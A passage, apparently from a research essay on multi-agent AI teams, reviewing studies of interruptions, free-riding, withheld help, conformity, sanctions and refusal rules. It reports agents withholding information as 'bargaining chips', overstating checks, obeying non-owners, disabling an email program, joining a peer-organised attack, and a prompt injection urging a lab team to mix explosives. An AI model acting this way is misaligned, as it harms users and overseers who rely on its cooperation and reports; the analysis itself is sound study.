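At Google, requests also inherit their class. When a server needs help from other servers to handle a critical request, its requests to them are critical by default. Google sets the class as close to the user as possible and overrides it only in specific cases. In a team of agents, the user or lead could set a class for each task, and every request made for that task would inherit it, so a coder couldn't raise the class of its own work. But trivial requests would inherit the class too. A question about the wording of a comment would count as critical if it came from the payment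 fix. Within a class, the reviewer can still rank requests by cost and handling time.

This description comes from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*. A completely rewritten second edition has since come out, so Google's current classes may differ.

### What switching costs an agent

If a critical request arrives halfway through a review, the reviewer has to decide whether to stop. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents return to unfinished work. It gave seven agents 200 programming tasks in stages. In one version, the agent worked through a task without interruption. In the other, it also worked on four unfinished tasks from the same project between stages. Each task had its own copy of the code, so the agent's partial work was safe.

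Switching between tasks lowered agents' completion rates by 11.5 percentage points on average, and by 6 to 15 points for individual agents. Claude Opus 5's rate, for example, fell from 53.5% to 41.5%. Some agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks or lost track of what they had already done. When agents returned to a task, the resumed stages alone used 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens as an entire uninterrupted session, perhaps because the agents had to reprocess the history of the other tasks.

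The average loss was 8.1 points when the other tasks involved files in the same folder and 14.9 points when they didn't. All seven agents showed this pattern, but the two groups contained different tasks, so location may not be the cause. The pattern still gives the reviewer some reason to handle changes to the same part of the code one after another when their priorities are similar.

Chang and colleagues removed most of the loss by adding software that selected the history relevant to the current task and kept a short record of the task's goal, progress and remaining work. When switching between tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash then completed 47% of them instead of 31.5%, and GLM-5.3 completed 48.5% instead of 43%. Both came within a point of their uninterrupted results. The researchers tested the software with only these two models. Switching among five unfinished tasks is also harder than stopping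 once for a short review, so a single interruption probably lowers the completion rate by less than the full 11.5 points.

Changing a request already in progress also causes problems. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that even capable web-browsing agents often carried on with outdated assumptions after an interruption that added to, revised or withdrew part of their task. A coder that updates its change during a review should say exactly what changed, and the reviewer should check which of its earlier findings still hold.

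### Interruptions and quiet time among people

Research on office workers is mixed on how harmful interruptions are. Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005), in *No Task Left Behind*, observed 24 employees of a financial technology company for over 700 hours. The employees were interrupted in 57% of their stretches of work, and about half the time they interrupted themselves. They returned to 77% of the interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes. Those 25 minutes include the time they spent working on about two other things before going back to the task, so they don't measure how long it takes to regain concentration.

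In a later experiment, interruptions made people answer emails faster. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people answer 12 emails in each of three conditions. Without interruptions, they needed 22.8 minutes. When a supervisor contacted them about every two minutes, they needed between 20 and 21 minutes, not counting the time spent on the supervisor's questions. They made no more errors than without interruptions, but they wrote shorter emails and reported more frustration, effort and stress, which rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale.

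The participants worked equally fast whether or not the supervisor's questions were about the same subject as the emails, although the employees in the earlier study had said that related interruptions helped them. Answering simple emails for an hour requires much less memory than debugging a program, so the experiment is weak evidence that a reviewer can be interrupted safely.

Perlow tried to change when interruptions happened. Twelve engineers kept logs on 35 days in total and judged 96% of their interactions helpful to someone, but only 10% urgent. Most of the non-urgent ones could have waited without harm, yet 95% of all interactions were spontaneous. Three quarters of the engineers' uninterrupted stretches of solo work lasted an hour or less.

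She and the team then agreed on quiet time, with no interruptions, until noon on three days a week. Of the 17 people in the group, 59% rated their productivity as above average during this phase. That fell to 41% when they instead set aside 11:00 to 15:00 every day for interaction, and rose to 65% when they went back to quiet mornings. The product launched on time, only the second in the division's history to do so, and a vice president credited the experiment. But the engineers rated themselves, and there was no comparison group.

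The gains had also mostly faded nine months after the last phase. Managers later tried to bring quiet time back, but the attempt failed because nobody had an incentive to respect it. Software can enforce such a rule for agents by holding all but the most critical messages until the current review is finished. Each review takes five minutes, so the delay would be short.

Requesters can help by batching, which means collecting several questions and sending them together. One of Perlow's engineers saved up his questions for a colleague in another division to avoid interrupting him repeatedly. This frustrated the engineer's team leader, who wanted him to get answers and finish his work as soon as possible. Batching saves the recipient time but makes the requester wait longer, so it works best for questions that aren't blocking any work.

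### A simulation of communication costs

*Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) simulates a software company in which messages take time. A manager agent divides a project among 4 to 16 workers. In each 15-minute step, an agent can work, send a message, reply or hold a meeting. A chat message takes 3 minutes to arrive, an email takes 9 minutes plus the time to write it, and a meeting occupies everyone for 30 minutes. The agents consider these times when they decide whom to contact and how.

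Each agent also has a score for how well it understands its task. The score starts at 0.3 and can rise to 1, and each hour of work is multiplied by it. A language model that knows the full task raises the score when the agent receives useful information. The table shows averages over five runs with GPT-4o on a project estimated at 40 hours.

| Policy | Hours to finish | Hours spent communicating | Efficiency |
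|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 33.5 | – | 1.19 |
| Fixed schedule | 36.25 | 8.12 | 1.10 |
| Free communication | 28.0 | 14.55 | 1.43 |
| Agents weigh the costs | 24.75 | 7.02 | 1.62 |

Efficiency here is progress divided by the time invested. Agents that weighed the trade-offs were 13% more efficient than those that could communicate freely, and 9 and 11% more efficient on the two smaller projects. The paper's abstract gives this advantage as more than 40%, but its main results don't support that figure. On the medium-sized project, the gain was 7% with GPT-5.2, 11% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best policy also depended on the work. On the smallest project, a fixed schedule was the most efficient of the four policies, at 1.60 compared with 1.45 for agents that weighed the trade-offs.

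Help requests raised the understanding score by 0.15 on average, meetings by 0.27 and progress updates not at all. A worker with a score of 0.3 needs ten hours to make three hours of progress. If a reply raises the score to 0.45, the same progress takes less than seven hours. The recipient spends one 15-minute step to save the worker more than three hours, so almost any relevant reply passes the team-benefit test. Real agents may understand a task well enough from the start, though, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't guarantee working code.

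The simulation offers little evidence about the order in which a busy recipient should answer requests. Help requests made up most of the messages, but the experiments didn't compare ways of ranking them. Sharing a team between projects also saved little time. Nine agents took 11.25 hours to finish one project and 21 hours to finish two at once, an hour and a half less than doing them one after the other.

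## Free-riding and withheld help

The test for whether help benefits a team depends on agents asking only when they need to and answering when they should. Agents can fail at either. A coder is free-riding if it sends the reviewer a failing test without first reading the error message that explains the problem. The reviewer is withholding help if it knows which settings file a coder needs and has time to reply but doesn't. Free-riding is a reason to decline more requests and withholding is a reason to grant more, so a rule that every agent should guard its time would reduce free-riding but make withholding worse.

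### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model worked together for 20 rounds. Each agent started with its own share of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it liked, and it kept a copy of anything it sent. A finished task earned $10,000 of game money for the agent that submitted it and nothing for the agents that had helped, but the researchers told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

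An agent's best strategy is to ask every holder for what it needs, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. It can then ask in one round and submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204 tasks, which served as the optimum.

OpenAI's o3 completed 34 tasks, or 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The best of the eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 79%. Scores barely correlated with the models' ratings on a public leaderboard (r = 0.16), but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) tested eleven models on other joint tasks and found a clear relationship, with the weakest models losing about half of their solo success when they had to coordinate and stronger models losing less.

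Withholding does a lot of damage when a task needs several answers. The o3 agents answered 60% of the requests they received. If a task needs four pieces of information, each held by a different agent that independently answers 60% of requests, all four arrive in only 0.6⁴ = 13% of cases. At a 95% answer rate, they arrive in 81%. The o3 agents could ask again in the next round, but repeating a request took time.

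### Unwilling or unable

To find out why the agents fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece from the agents listed as holding it, and those agents decided whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. The table shows results as a percentage of the optimum.

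| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |

The o3 agents did almost perfectly when they could count on answers, so they understood the task. They did badly when results depended on their own answers. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agents helped when asked but were poor at asking for help.

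The agents' written reasoning supports this reading of o3. About 39% of its private notes mentioned withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it would have lost nothing by giving it away. The researchers counted these notes by searching for set phrases, and a model's notes don't always reveal why it acts as it does.

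The evidence that o3-mini withheld help is weaker. Its output fell from 50% to 17% when software took over the requests. Withholding alone can't explain that, because better requests should not have lowered output. In normal runs, o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received and hardly ever wrote about withholding. With automated requests, it also failed to submit about 40% of the tasks for which it had every piece. The software sent requests every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the volume of messages. GPT-5-mini's output also halved. An overloaded agent can look uncooperative, so a team should check the agent's queue before concluding that it refuses to help.

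### Getting agents to share

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies. The explicit protocol added instructions to request everything you need, send what others ask for, and submit finished tasks immediately. The incentive paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. Limited visibility hid the other agents' revenue, public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows how many tasks each team completed, out of an optimum of 204.

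| Model | No remedy | Protocol | Incentive | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |

The paper recommends protocols for agents that lack skill and incentives for agents that withhold help. Its results suggest protocols are more widely useful. Protocols raised every model's average, and GPT-5-mini, which the paper counts among the withholding models, gained more from the protocol than from payment. Only o3 clearly responded better to payment, and it still reached less than half of the optimum. For most models, the general instruction to cooperate was apparently too vague, and a specific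 instruction to answer requests worked better.

Rewarding agents for answers also encourages unnecessary ones. With the incentive, Gemini 2.5 Pro sent 126 truthful answers for every 100 requests, up from 108. This was harmless in the experiment, where messages carried no penalty, but in a real team each unrequested answer would take up some of the recipient's context. The limited-visibility results are hard to interpret because the researchers hid three things at once. Claude Sonnet 4's decline was also small compared with the variation between runs.

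Neither more time nor more agents solved the problem. Over 30 rounds, o3 reached about a quarter of the optimum. When the number of agents doubled from ten to 20, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 65% of the optimum to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1 completed slightly fewer tasks in total.

All eight models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. Results from related work are mixed. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained three models to collaborate. After training, they shared more private information and shared it earlier, but the rate of withholding failures stayed almost the same (18.5% before and 18.7% after). *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six economic games. Larger models came closer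 to the best outcome for the group, and versions trained to reason at length were no less cooperative on average. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is therefore probably specific to those two models, rather than a sign that more capable models generally cooperate less.

### Leaving the work to others

Economists study free-riding with public-goods games. In the version used by *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), four players each receive 20 credits a round and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every credit in the project pays 0.4 to each player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 credits. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24. Similarly, a coder that hands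 all its debugging to the reviewer saves its own time but delays the whole team.

In public-goods games, people typically contribute 40 to 60% of their credits in the early rounds and less as the game goes on. By contrast, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that seven of eleven language models contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, and only one contributed less.

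The models' instructions can matter more than such tendencies. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four games that reward selfish play. In one-off games, the recent models almost always chose the selfish option, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but contributed only about a fifth of the time in the public-goods game. Peers that serve the same user can share a goal, as the agents in the zero-cost experiment did. A recipient has more reason to expect deliberate free-riding from peers that work for different companies, because their situation is closer to that of the players in *CoopEval*.

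Agents can also pass on work without any selfish motive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when users' prompts neither required nor forbade subagents, Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Using a subagent isn't free-riding, because subagents exist only to do such jobs. But the gap suggests that replacing one model with another could greatly change how much work a peer receives, even if the instructions stay the same. Delegation isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness either. Among incomplete reviews by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable, 56% of those that used subagents overstated how much the agent had checked, compared with 74% of those that didn't. The agents chose when to delegate, so differences in the tasks may explain the lower rate.

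### Reduced effort in groups

In social loafing, people put less effort into a task because they are working in a group. *Social Loafing* (Karau and Williams, 1993) combined 78 studies and found the effect across many tasks and populations. The effect depended strongly on whether others could evaluate each person's contribution and whether that person found the task meaningful.

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, looked for something similar in language models. They gave each model a task and a description of up to five other models that agreed on a wrong answer, rather than running live teams. On tasks based on software issues, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% without peers to 23% with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became less accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no loafing.

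Much of the drop described as a "bystander effect" looks like conformity rather than reduced effort. In one condition with two peers, the reasoning was valid in 68% of cases but the final answer was right in only 23%, so the models had often done the work and then abandoned their conclusion. Reversing the order of two peers in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, which is also easier to explain by deference than by reduced effort. A reviewer could make the same mistake if a coder's message says that two other agents have already approved the change. The reviewer should finish its own check before it reads their opinions.

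The *No Reset* experiment is better evidence of reduced effort, although its agents worked alone. Together, the two results give a team reason to judge a review by the checks the agent ran, since an agent can confidently approve something after doing very little work or by relying on somebody else's opinion.

### One bad member

A single uncooperative agent can ruin a shared resource. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated four agents sharing a renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake. The resource lasted all 12 rounds when four GPT-4.1-mini agents cooperated, but 5.2 rounds on average when the researchers scripted one of them to be greedy, deceptive or otherwise uncooperative. With GPT-5-mini agents, the resource's lifespan fell from 12 rounds to 6.

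Cooperative teams were perfectly stable only with the two GPT models, though the paper's abstract contrasts this collapse with the stability of cooperative teams in general. Teams of Mistral-7B exhausted the resource after one round with or without a bad member. A reviewer's time also differs from a fish stock, because an hour wasted today doesn't reduce the hours available tomorrow. The comparison fits a shared token budget better, since one agent can use it all up and stop everyone's work.

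A team without slack can fail because of a small lapse. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six agents 40 units each and ten rounds to collect 120 units in a common pool. If the pool fell short, the agents risked losing everything they had kept. An equal split requires two units per agent per round. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. Teams whose members contributed more than their share could absorb the loss. A release that needs every planned review by 17:00 has no such slack, so it fails if one agent stops five minutes early.

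Generous teammates also made free-riding more common. When grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20, which contributed far more than its share, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 10.5 units, about half of a fair share. The models responded much less well to the stakes. Four of the five gave roughly the same amount at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when missing the target had no consequences. An agent that behaves this way may help just as readily when its help is useless, so its willingness to answer requests doesn't prove that it triages them well.

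Teams usually notice a bad member, but noticing doesn't always help. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four GPT-5.4-mini agents make soup in a three-minute cooking game. In some runs, hidden instructions made one agent promise one thing and do another, take over other agents' jobs, or put ingredients in inconvenient places. For each behavior, the others named the culprit in at least 88% of runs. Performance recovered most clearly when the agent broke its promises. In 61% of those runs, a teammate named the agent and described the problem in the same message, compared with only 31% of runs with misplaced ingredients, where teammates often just repeated their orders.

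The researchers also told the agents more forcefully to identify who was causing trouble. Teams with the agent that misplaced ingredients improved from 2.7 soups to 4.8, but healthy teams fell from 8.0 to 5.0 because agents blamed each other for ordinary delays. If every team were either healthy or had this kind of bad member, the stronger instruction would raise the average score only if more than about 59% of teams had a bad member, since it adds 2.1 soups for those teams and loses 3 for healthy ones. A reviewer that suspects free-riding should therefore describe the problem, for example "this test fails because the file is missing", before it accuses anyone of laziness.

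### Reciprocity and reputation

A recipient can also discourage free-riding by considering the requester's past behaviour. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which the same pair of agents meets repeatedly, from indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. Indirect reciprocity needs a reputation system that records and shares agents' behaviour.

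Tewolde and colleagues compared these arrangements with two others, mediators and contracts. A mediator is a third party that players can hand their decisions to. It follows a published plan, such as "cooperate only if everyone has handed over". A contract makes players pay each other depending on what they do. In theory, every arrangement can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the six models achieved, where 0% means everyone plays selfishly and 100% means everyone cooperates.

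| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Reputation, with the records of earlier partners as well | 23% |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

Repeated play did much better than reputation, which is encouraging for teams whose members work together every day. It did better still, reaching 99%, when the researchers simulated a population in which higher-scoring models replaced lower-scoring ones. Reputation did badly because the models did not reward helpfulness. In 80 to 100% of cases they defected against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

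Showing agents more history can make them less cooperative. In *CoopEval*, reputation worked better when agents saw fewer past rounds. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated in 99% of rounds of a two-player dilemma when it saw one past round, but in only 25% when it saw 80. Several other models stayed near 100% regardless of how many rounds they saw. A short summary of a coder's recent requests is probably safer than a log of every past disagreement.

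The simplest reputation scores also count any refusal as bad, because they are based only on what an agent did. If the reviewer declines to debug for a coder that never tries, the reviewer's score falls as if it had withheld help. More complex scores account for whom the agent refused, but they require a reliable judge. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge behaviour in a three-player game. In theory, most of their judgements could allow agents that never cooperate to spread.

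### A ledger of requests

File-sharing networks had to deal with large-scale free-riding. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free Riding on Gnutella*, sampled a day's messages on the Gnutella network. Almost 70% of its users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses. Gnutella did not require users to give anything back. In BitTorrent, a later system, each user's program uploads mainly to those that upload to it, but it regularly gives a randomly chosen user a turn so that newcomers with nothing to offer yet can get started.

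A team could adopt a stricter version with a ledger. Suppose each agent may make ten requests a day plus one for each request it fulfils that day. This differs from a fixed per-sender quota because helping earns the right to ask. If r is the number of requests an agent makes and f the number it fulfils, the rule is

r ≤ 10 + f, or r − f ≤ 10

The ledger therefore limits how far an agent's requests can exceed the help it gives, rather than how much it asks for. In a team with specialised roles, it is normal for some agents to ask for more help than they give. In an eight-hour day at 9 requests an hour, the six coders need 72 reviews, or 12 each. If nobody asks the coders for anything, each has to stop after ten. The ledger then blocks 12 reviews a day, although the reviewer has time for 96 and nobody has done anything wrong.

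The table shows how the rule could treat four agents in a larger team.

| Agent | Requests it needs | Requests it fulfils | Allowance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 5 | 60 | 70 | 65 unused |
| Experienced coder | 12 | 4 | 14 | 2 unused |
| Payments specialist | 16 | 1 | 11 | 5 blocked |
| New coder | 18 | 0 | 10 | 8 blocked |

The payments specialist needs extra security checks because its code is risky, and few colleagues have questions that only it can answer. The new coder doesn't know the codebase, so it has to ask a lot and nobody asks it anything. Both could be working exactly as the user wants. The reviewer earns an allowance it has no use for, so the ledger gives it no reason to help with a sixty-first request.

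A ledger, like a quota, should count minutes of work. Otherwise, an agent could earn credits fastest by answering easy questions and leaving the hard ones. A better ledger would also give credit for justified refusals and useful redirects, because the reviewer would otherwise earn a credit for approving a change it had not read and nothing for properly refusing to approve it.

Two agents can't cheat this ledger by swapping trivial questions, because asking a question uses as much allowance as answering one earns. Copies are a bigger risk. If a coder starts five helpers and each uses its ten free requests to ask the coder trivial questions, the coder's allowance grows by 50. To prevent this, the software would have to assign allowances to the user or company behind the agents instead of to each agent.

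Even with these changes, a ledger makes little sense as a hard limit within a team that serves one user, because the user cares whether a request saves the team time, not whether the requester has earned help. The ledger is more useful there for spotting agents that may be asking for too much help. If one coder makes far more requests than others with the same job, the lead can check a few to see whether the coder could have found the answers itself. A binding ledger is easier to justify between companies, because each principal pays for the help its own agent gives and has no other assurance of getting something in return.

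### Sanctions

Earlier human experiments cited by Kumar and colleagues found that letting players fine one another can reduce overuse of a shared resource by 30 to 60%. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, reproduced the pattern with simulated agents that followed fixed rules. Each agent occasionally checked a random peer and could fine that peer only for taking more than the group's limit. Cooperation faded after the researchers turned the fines off.

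Language models use fines less wisely. In the benchmark of eleven models, agents bought punishment in a median of 97% of runs, and contributions fell furthest for the models that spent the most on it. Contributions stayed the same only for the two models that never punished anyone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) points to one reason. The models it tested punished high contributors more than low ones, and some did so in the first round, before they had anything to retaliate for. As a result, punishment slightly reduced contributions.

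These games are artificial, but they give a reason not to let peers punish each other at their own discretion. A reviewer that lowers the priority of coders it considers lazy might choose the wrong ones, and a busy coder that makes many good requests would be especially at risk. Gupta and colleagues' rule-based agents suggest a safer design, in which software applies a published rule to facts it can check. For example, it could return any debugging request that lacks either the error message or a description of what the coder has already tried. An honest requester can add these in a few seconds, and no one has to judge its character.

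### Making contributions visible

The research on social loafing suggests another remedy, letting others see what each member contributes, though it matters what they are shown. In the zero-cost experiment, agents could see one another's revenue, which came from finished tasks and did not reflect the help behind them. Hiding the revenue along with the other information raised output for most models.

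An operator that keeps the most productive agents can make the same mistake. In Huynh and colleagues' game, all agents in a group benefit from the pool, so the one that contributes least ends up with the most. The researchers calculated what would happen if agents in a single group copied their better-off members. At a 90% risk of loss, groups of the models this process favoured reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. When agents came from a larger population that mixed across groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed its fair share.

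In the coding team, counting finished changes would favour a coder that constantly asks for help and never gives any. The operator could instead compare how whole teams perform with and without a particular model. It could also record how long each agent spends helping and have the requester note whether the answer solved the problem. The operator would need to check these notes occasionally, because coders that depend on the reviewer have a reason to rate it well, and agents that thank one another by default may call any answer useful.

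## When a request should be refused whatever the workload

An agent should refuse an improper request even when its queue is empty. Some requests only look improper, though, so the agent has to ask a question or check a fact before deciding.

### Grounds for refusal

**The requester lacks authority.** A coder needs no special authority to ask for an ordinary review, but does need it to ask for an action that overrides someone else's decision, such as deleting their work, granting access or waiving a test. If the coder says the user or the lead approved the action, the reviewer should verify that. If the coder names no approval, the reviewer should refuse, however good the coder's argument is. OpenAI requires its models to stay within the scope they have agreed with the user. If an action outside that scope seems to be in the user's best interest, the model has to ask the user for a wider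 scope.

**The request conflicts with the principal's instructions.** Suppose the user has frozen the database design until Monday, and a coder asks the reviewer to approve a change to it. The reviewer should refuse. If the coder says the user has lifted the freeze, the reviewer should look for the user's own message. A change that only corrects a comment in the database file is a harder case. The reviewer should consider what the freeze is for, and ask the user if that doesn't settle it. The coder can supply facts but can't decide what the user meant. Under OpenAI's rules, models should disregard even dramatic appeals from sources with less authority, such as a claim that thousands of people will die unless the model complies.

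**The action would cause harm.** Suppose a coder that wants a clean test asks the reviewer to run a script that empties the customer table. If the script points at the live database, the reviewer should refuse. If it may point at a test copy, the reviewer should check, since that takes seconds and a mistake could be permanent. The reviewer can also refuse only the harmful part and create an empty test copy for the coder. A harmful request doesn't entitle the reviewer to police its peers. OpenAI bars its models from acting as enforcers of laws or morality, so a reviewer that declines to run the script should not then lock the coder out of the codebase.

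**The reply would reveal private information.** Suppose a test agent asks for 50 customer records to reproduce a fault. The reviewer should refuse to send them and could offer invented records that trigger the same fault. If the test agent insists on a real record, the reviewer should ask which field matters and whether the user allows sharing it. Privacy depends partly on context. Under OpenAI's rules, a model may give out an official's office phone number but not a personal one, even if the personal number is online.

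An agent can also leak information without answering anyone. In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page offers to check a user's tax credit if the assistant opens an address that contains the user's social security number and income. Opening the address would disclose both. A peer's message could contain the same kind of link.

**The facts are missing or contradictory.** A coder might write "please merge the login fix" but link to the payments branch. Only the coder knows which change it meant, so the reviewer should ask, and should refuse to merge until the contradiction is resolved. If the coder also claims that the tests passed, the reviewer can check the test log without asking.

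OpenAI has a graded rule for instructions that a model finds in tool output, and the rule also suits messages from peers. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to its task and follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk. It should ask when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects. In all other cases, it should make its best guess and state its assumption prominently.

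**The recipient cannot do it.** If a coder asks a reviewer to load-test servers that the reviewer can't reach, the reviewer should refuse at once and name an agent that has access. Resending the request later won't help. The reviewer should not try to get around a missing permission, because someone may have withheld it on purpose.

### What developers' published rules require

Under OpenAI's rules, a peer's authority can depend on how the software delivers its message. Tool results and quoted text have no authority, but developers can also put other data in user messages, where the model treats plain text as the user's instructions. A careless developer could therefore give every peer the user's authority without noticing. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put such data in special blocks for untrusted text.

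The rules are more specific about delegated work. An agent that delegates must ensure that its subagents and any third parties keep to the scope it agreed with the user and stop when the user tells them to. Hacking, deception, acquiring resources and creating subagents always need explicit authorisation. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a fixed format, with the permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. If a coder attached such a record to its request, the reviewer's software could reject anything outside that scope without calling the model.

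Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft that should guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal reported in September 2026, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

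OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules often lead to the same reply. Suppose a missing permission blocks a coder's release, and the coder asks the reviewer to approve the release through another account. Under OpenAI's rules, the reviewer should refuse because the coder can't widen the scope that the user set. Under Microsoft's, it should refuse because missing the release is better than evading the permission. OpenAI's rules are more useful for ordinary requests because they also cover when to comply and when to ask. Anthropic has a rule explicitly about peers, but it applies only to Claude Code, where a message from another session can't approve a permission prompt.

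These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI warns its models against saying yes to everything "like a sycophant", and acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow its rules.

### Agents that comply too readily

In a two-week test, Shapira and colleagues distinguished an agent's owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions, from everyone else who could write to it. Agents nevertheless followed instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands on their own machines. They were also vulnerable to people who posed as the owner. In one conflict over a secret, an agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its whole email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

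Other attempts failed. For example, agents refused to help forge an email's sender and resisted an attempt to manipulate them. The testers were human researchers trying to break the agents, and they collected cases rather than rates, so the study can't show how often an agent would obey an ordinary peer. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, which probably made things worse because a persuasive stranger could change an agent's rules as well as its next action. An operator can avoid this by storing the rules where the agent can't edit them.

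Requests from other agents may be harder to resist than requests from people. Security researchers reported in 2025 that some models carried out harmful commands from peer agents after resisting the same commands from users. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, many agents recognised that an attack organised by other agents was out of scope but joined it anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers.

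Peers can also talk an agent out of a correct judgement. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built a test called KAIROS from 3,000 multiple-choice questions. A model first answers alone. It then sees the question again, together with the answers of simulated peers and a record of how often they agreed with it in earlier rounds. Each peer repeats the model's answer or opposes it with a more or less plausible alternative. The test measures resistance R, the share of correct answers that the model keeps, and utility U, the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If the model alone is right with probability a, its accuracy after hearing from peers is

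aR + (1 − a)U

Suppose the reviewer judges 80 of 100 changes correctly by itself. After reading its peers' opinions, it abandons 10% of its correct judgements and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. It loses 8 and gains 6, so its accuracy falls to 78%. The more accurate an agent is, the more correct judgements it can lose, and the better its peers have to be for their opinions to improve its accuracy.

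Song and colleagues found that models typically lost more correct answers than they gained. The study's design explains some of this. Each peer picked one of three behaviours at random, and only one produced the right answer, so about two thirds of the peers' answers were wrong. Real peers are usually more reliable. The study also counted peers as trustworthy if they had agreed with the model before, even if the model had been wrong.

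Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers gave the best overall performance but, more worryingly, made the models more sensitive to peers. A developer that trains a reviewer only to be accurate could therefore make it easier to sway. The same weakness could affect decisions about permission. If three coders agree that the user wouldn't mind skipping the payment tests, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the user would mind.

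### Defences that make agents refuse too much

An operator worried that its agents will comply with harmful requests may tell them to be suspicious, but suspicious agents also refuse legitimate requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents had started a normal task, an attacker sent one of them a message designed to make the team mix explosive chemicals. Agents often rewrote the message and passed it on, so the agent operating the robot could receive the instruction from a colleague it trusted.

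The researchers tried two defences, a general safety instruction and an invented memory of the agent safely handling a different malicious request, such as an urgent order to ship the laboratory's microscopes to a strange address. In the passive versions the agent only had to refuse, while in the active versions it also warned its colleagues. In a separate test, agents received harmless but unusual requests. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

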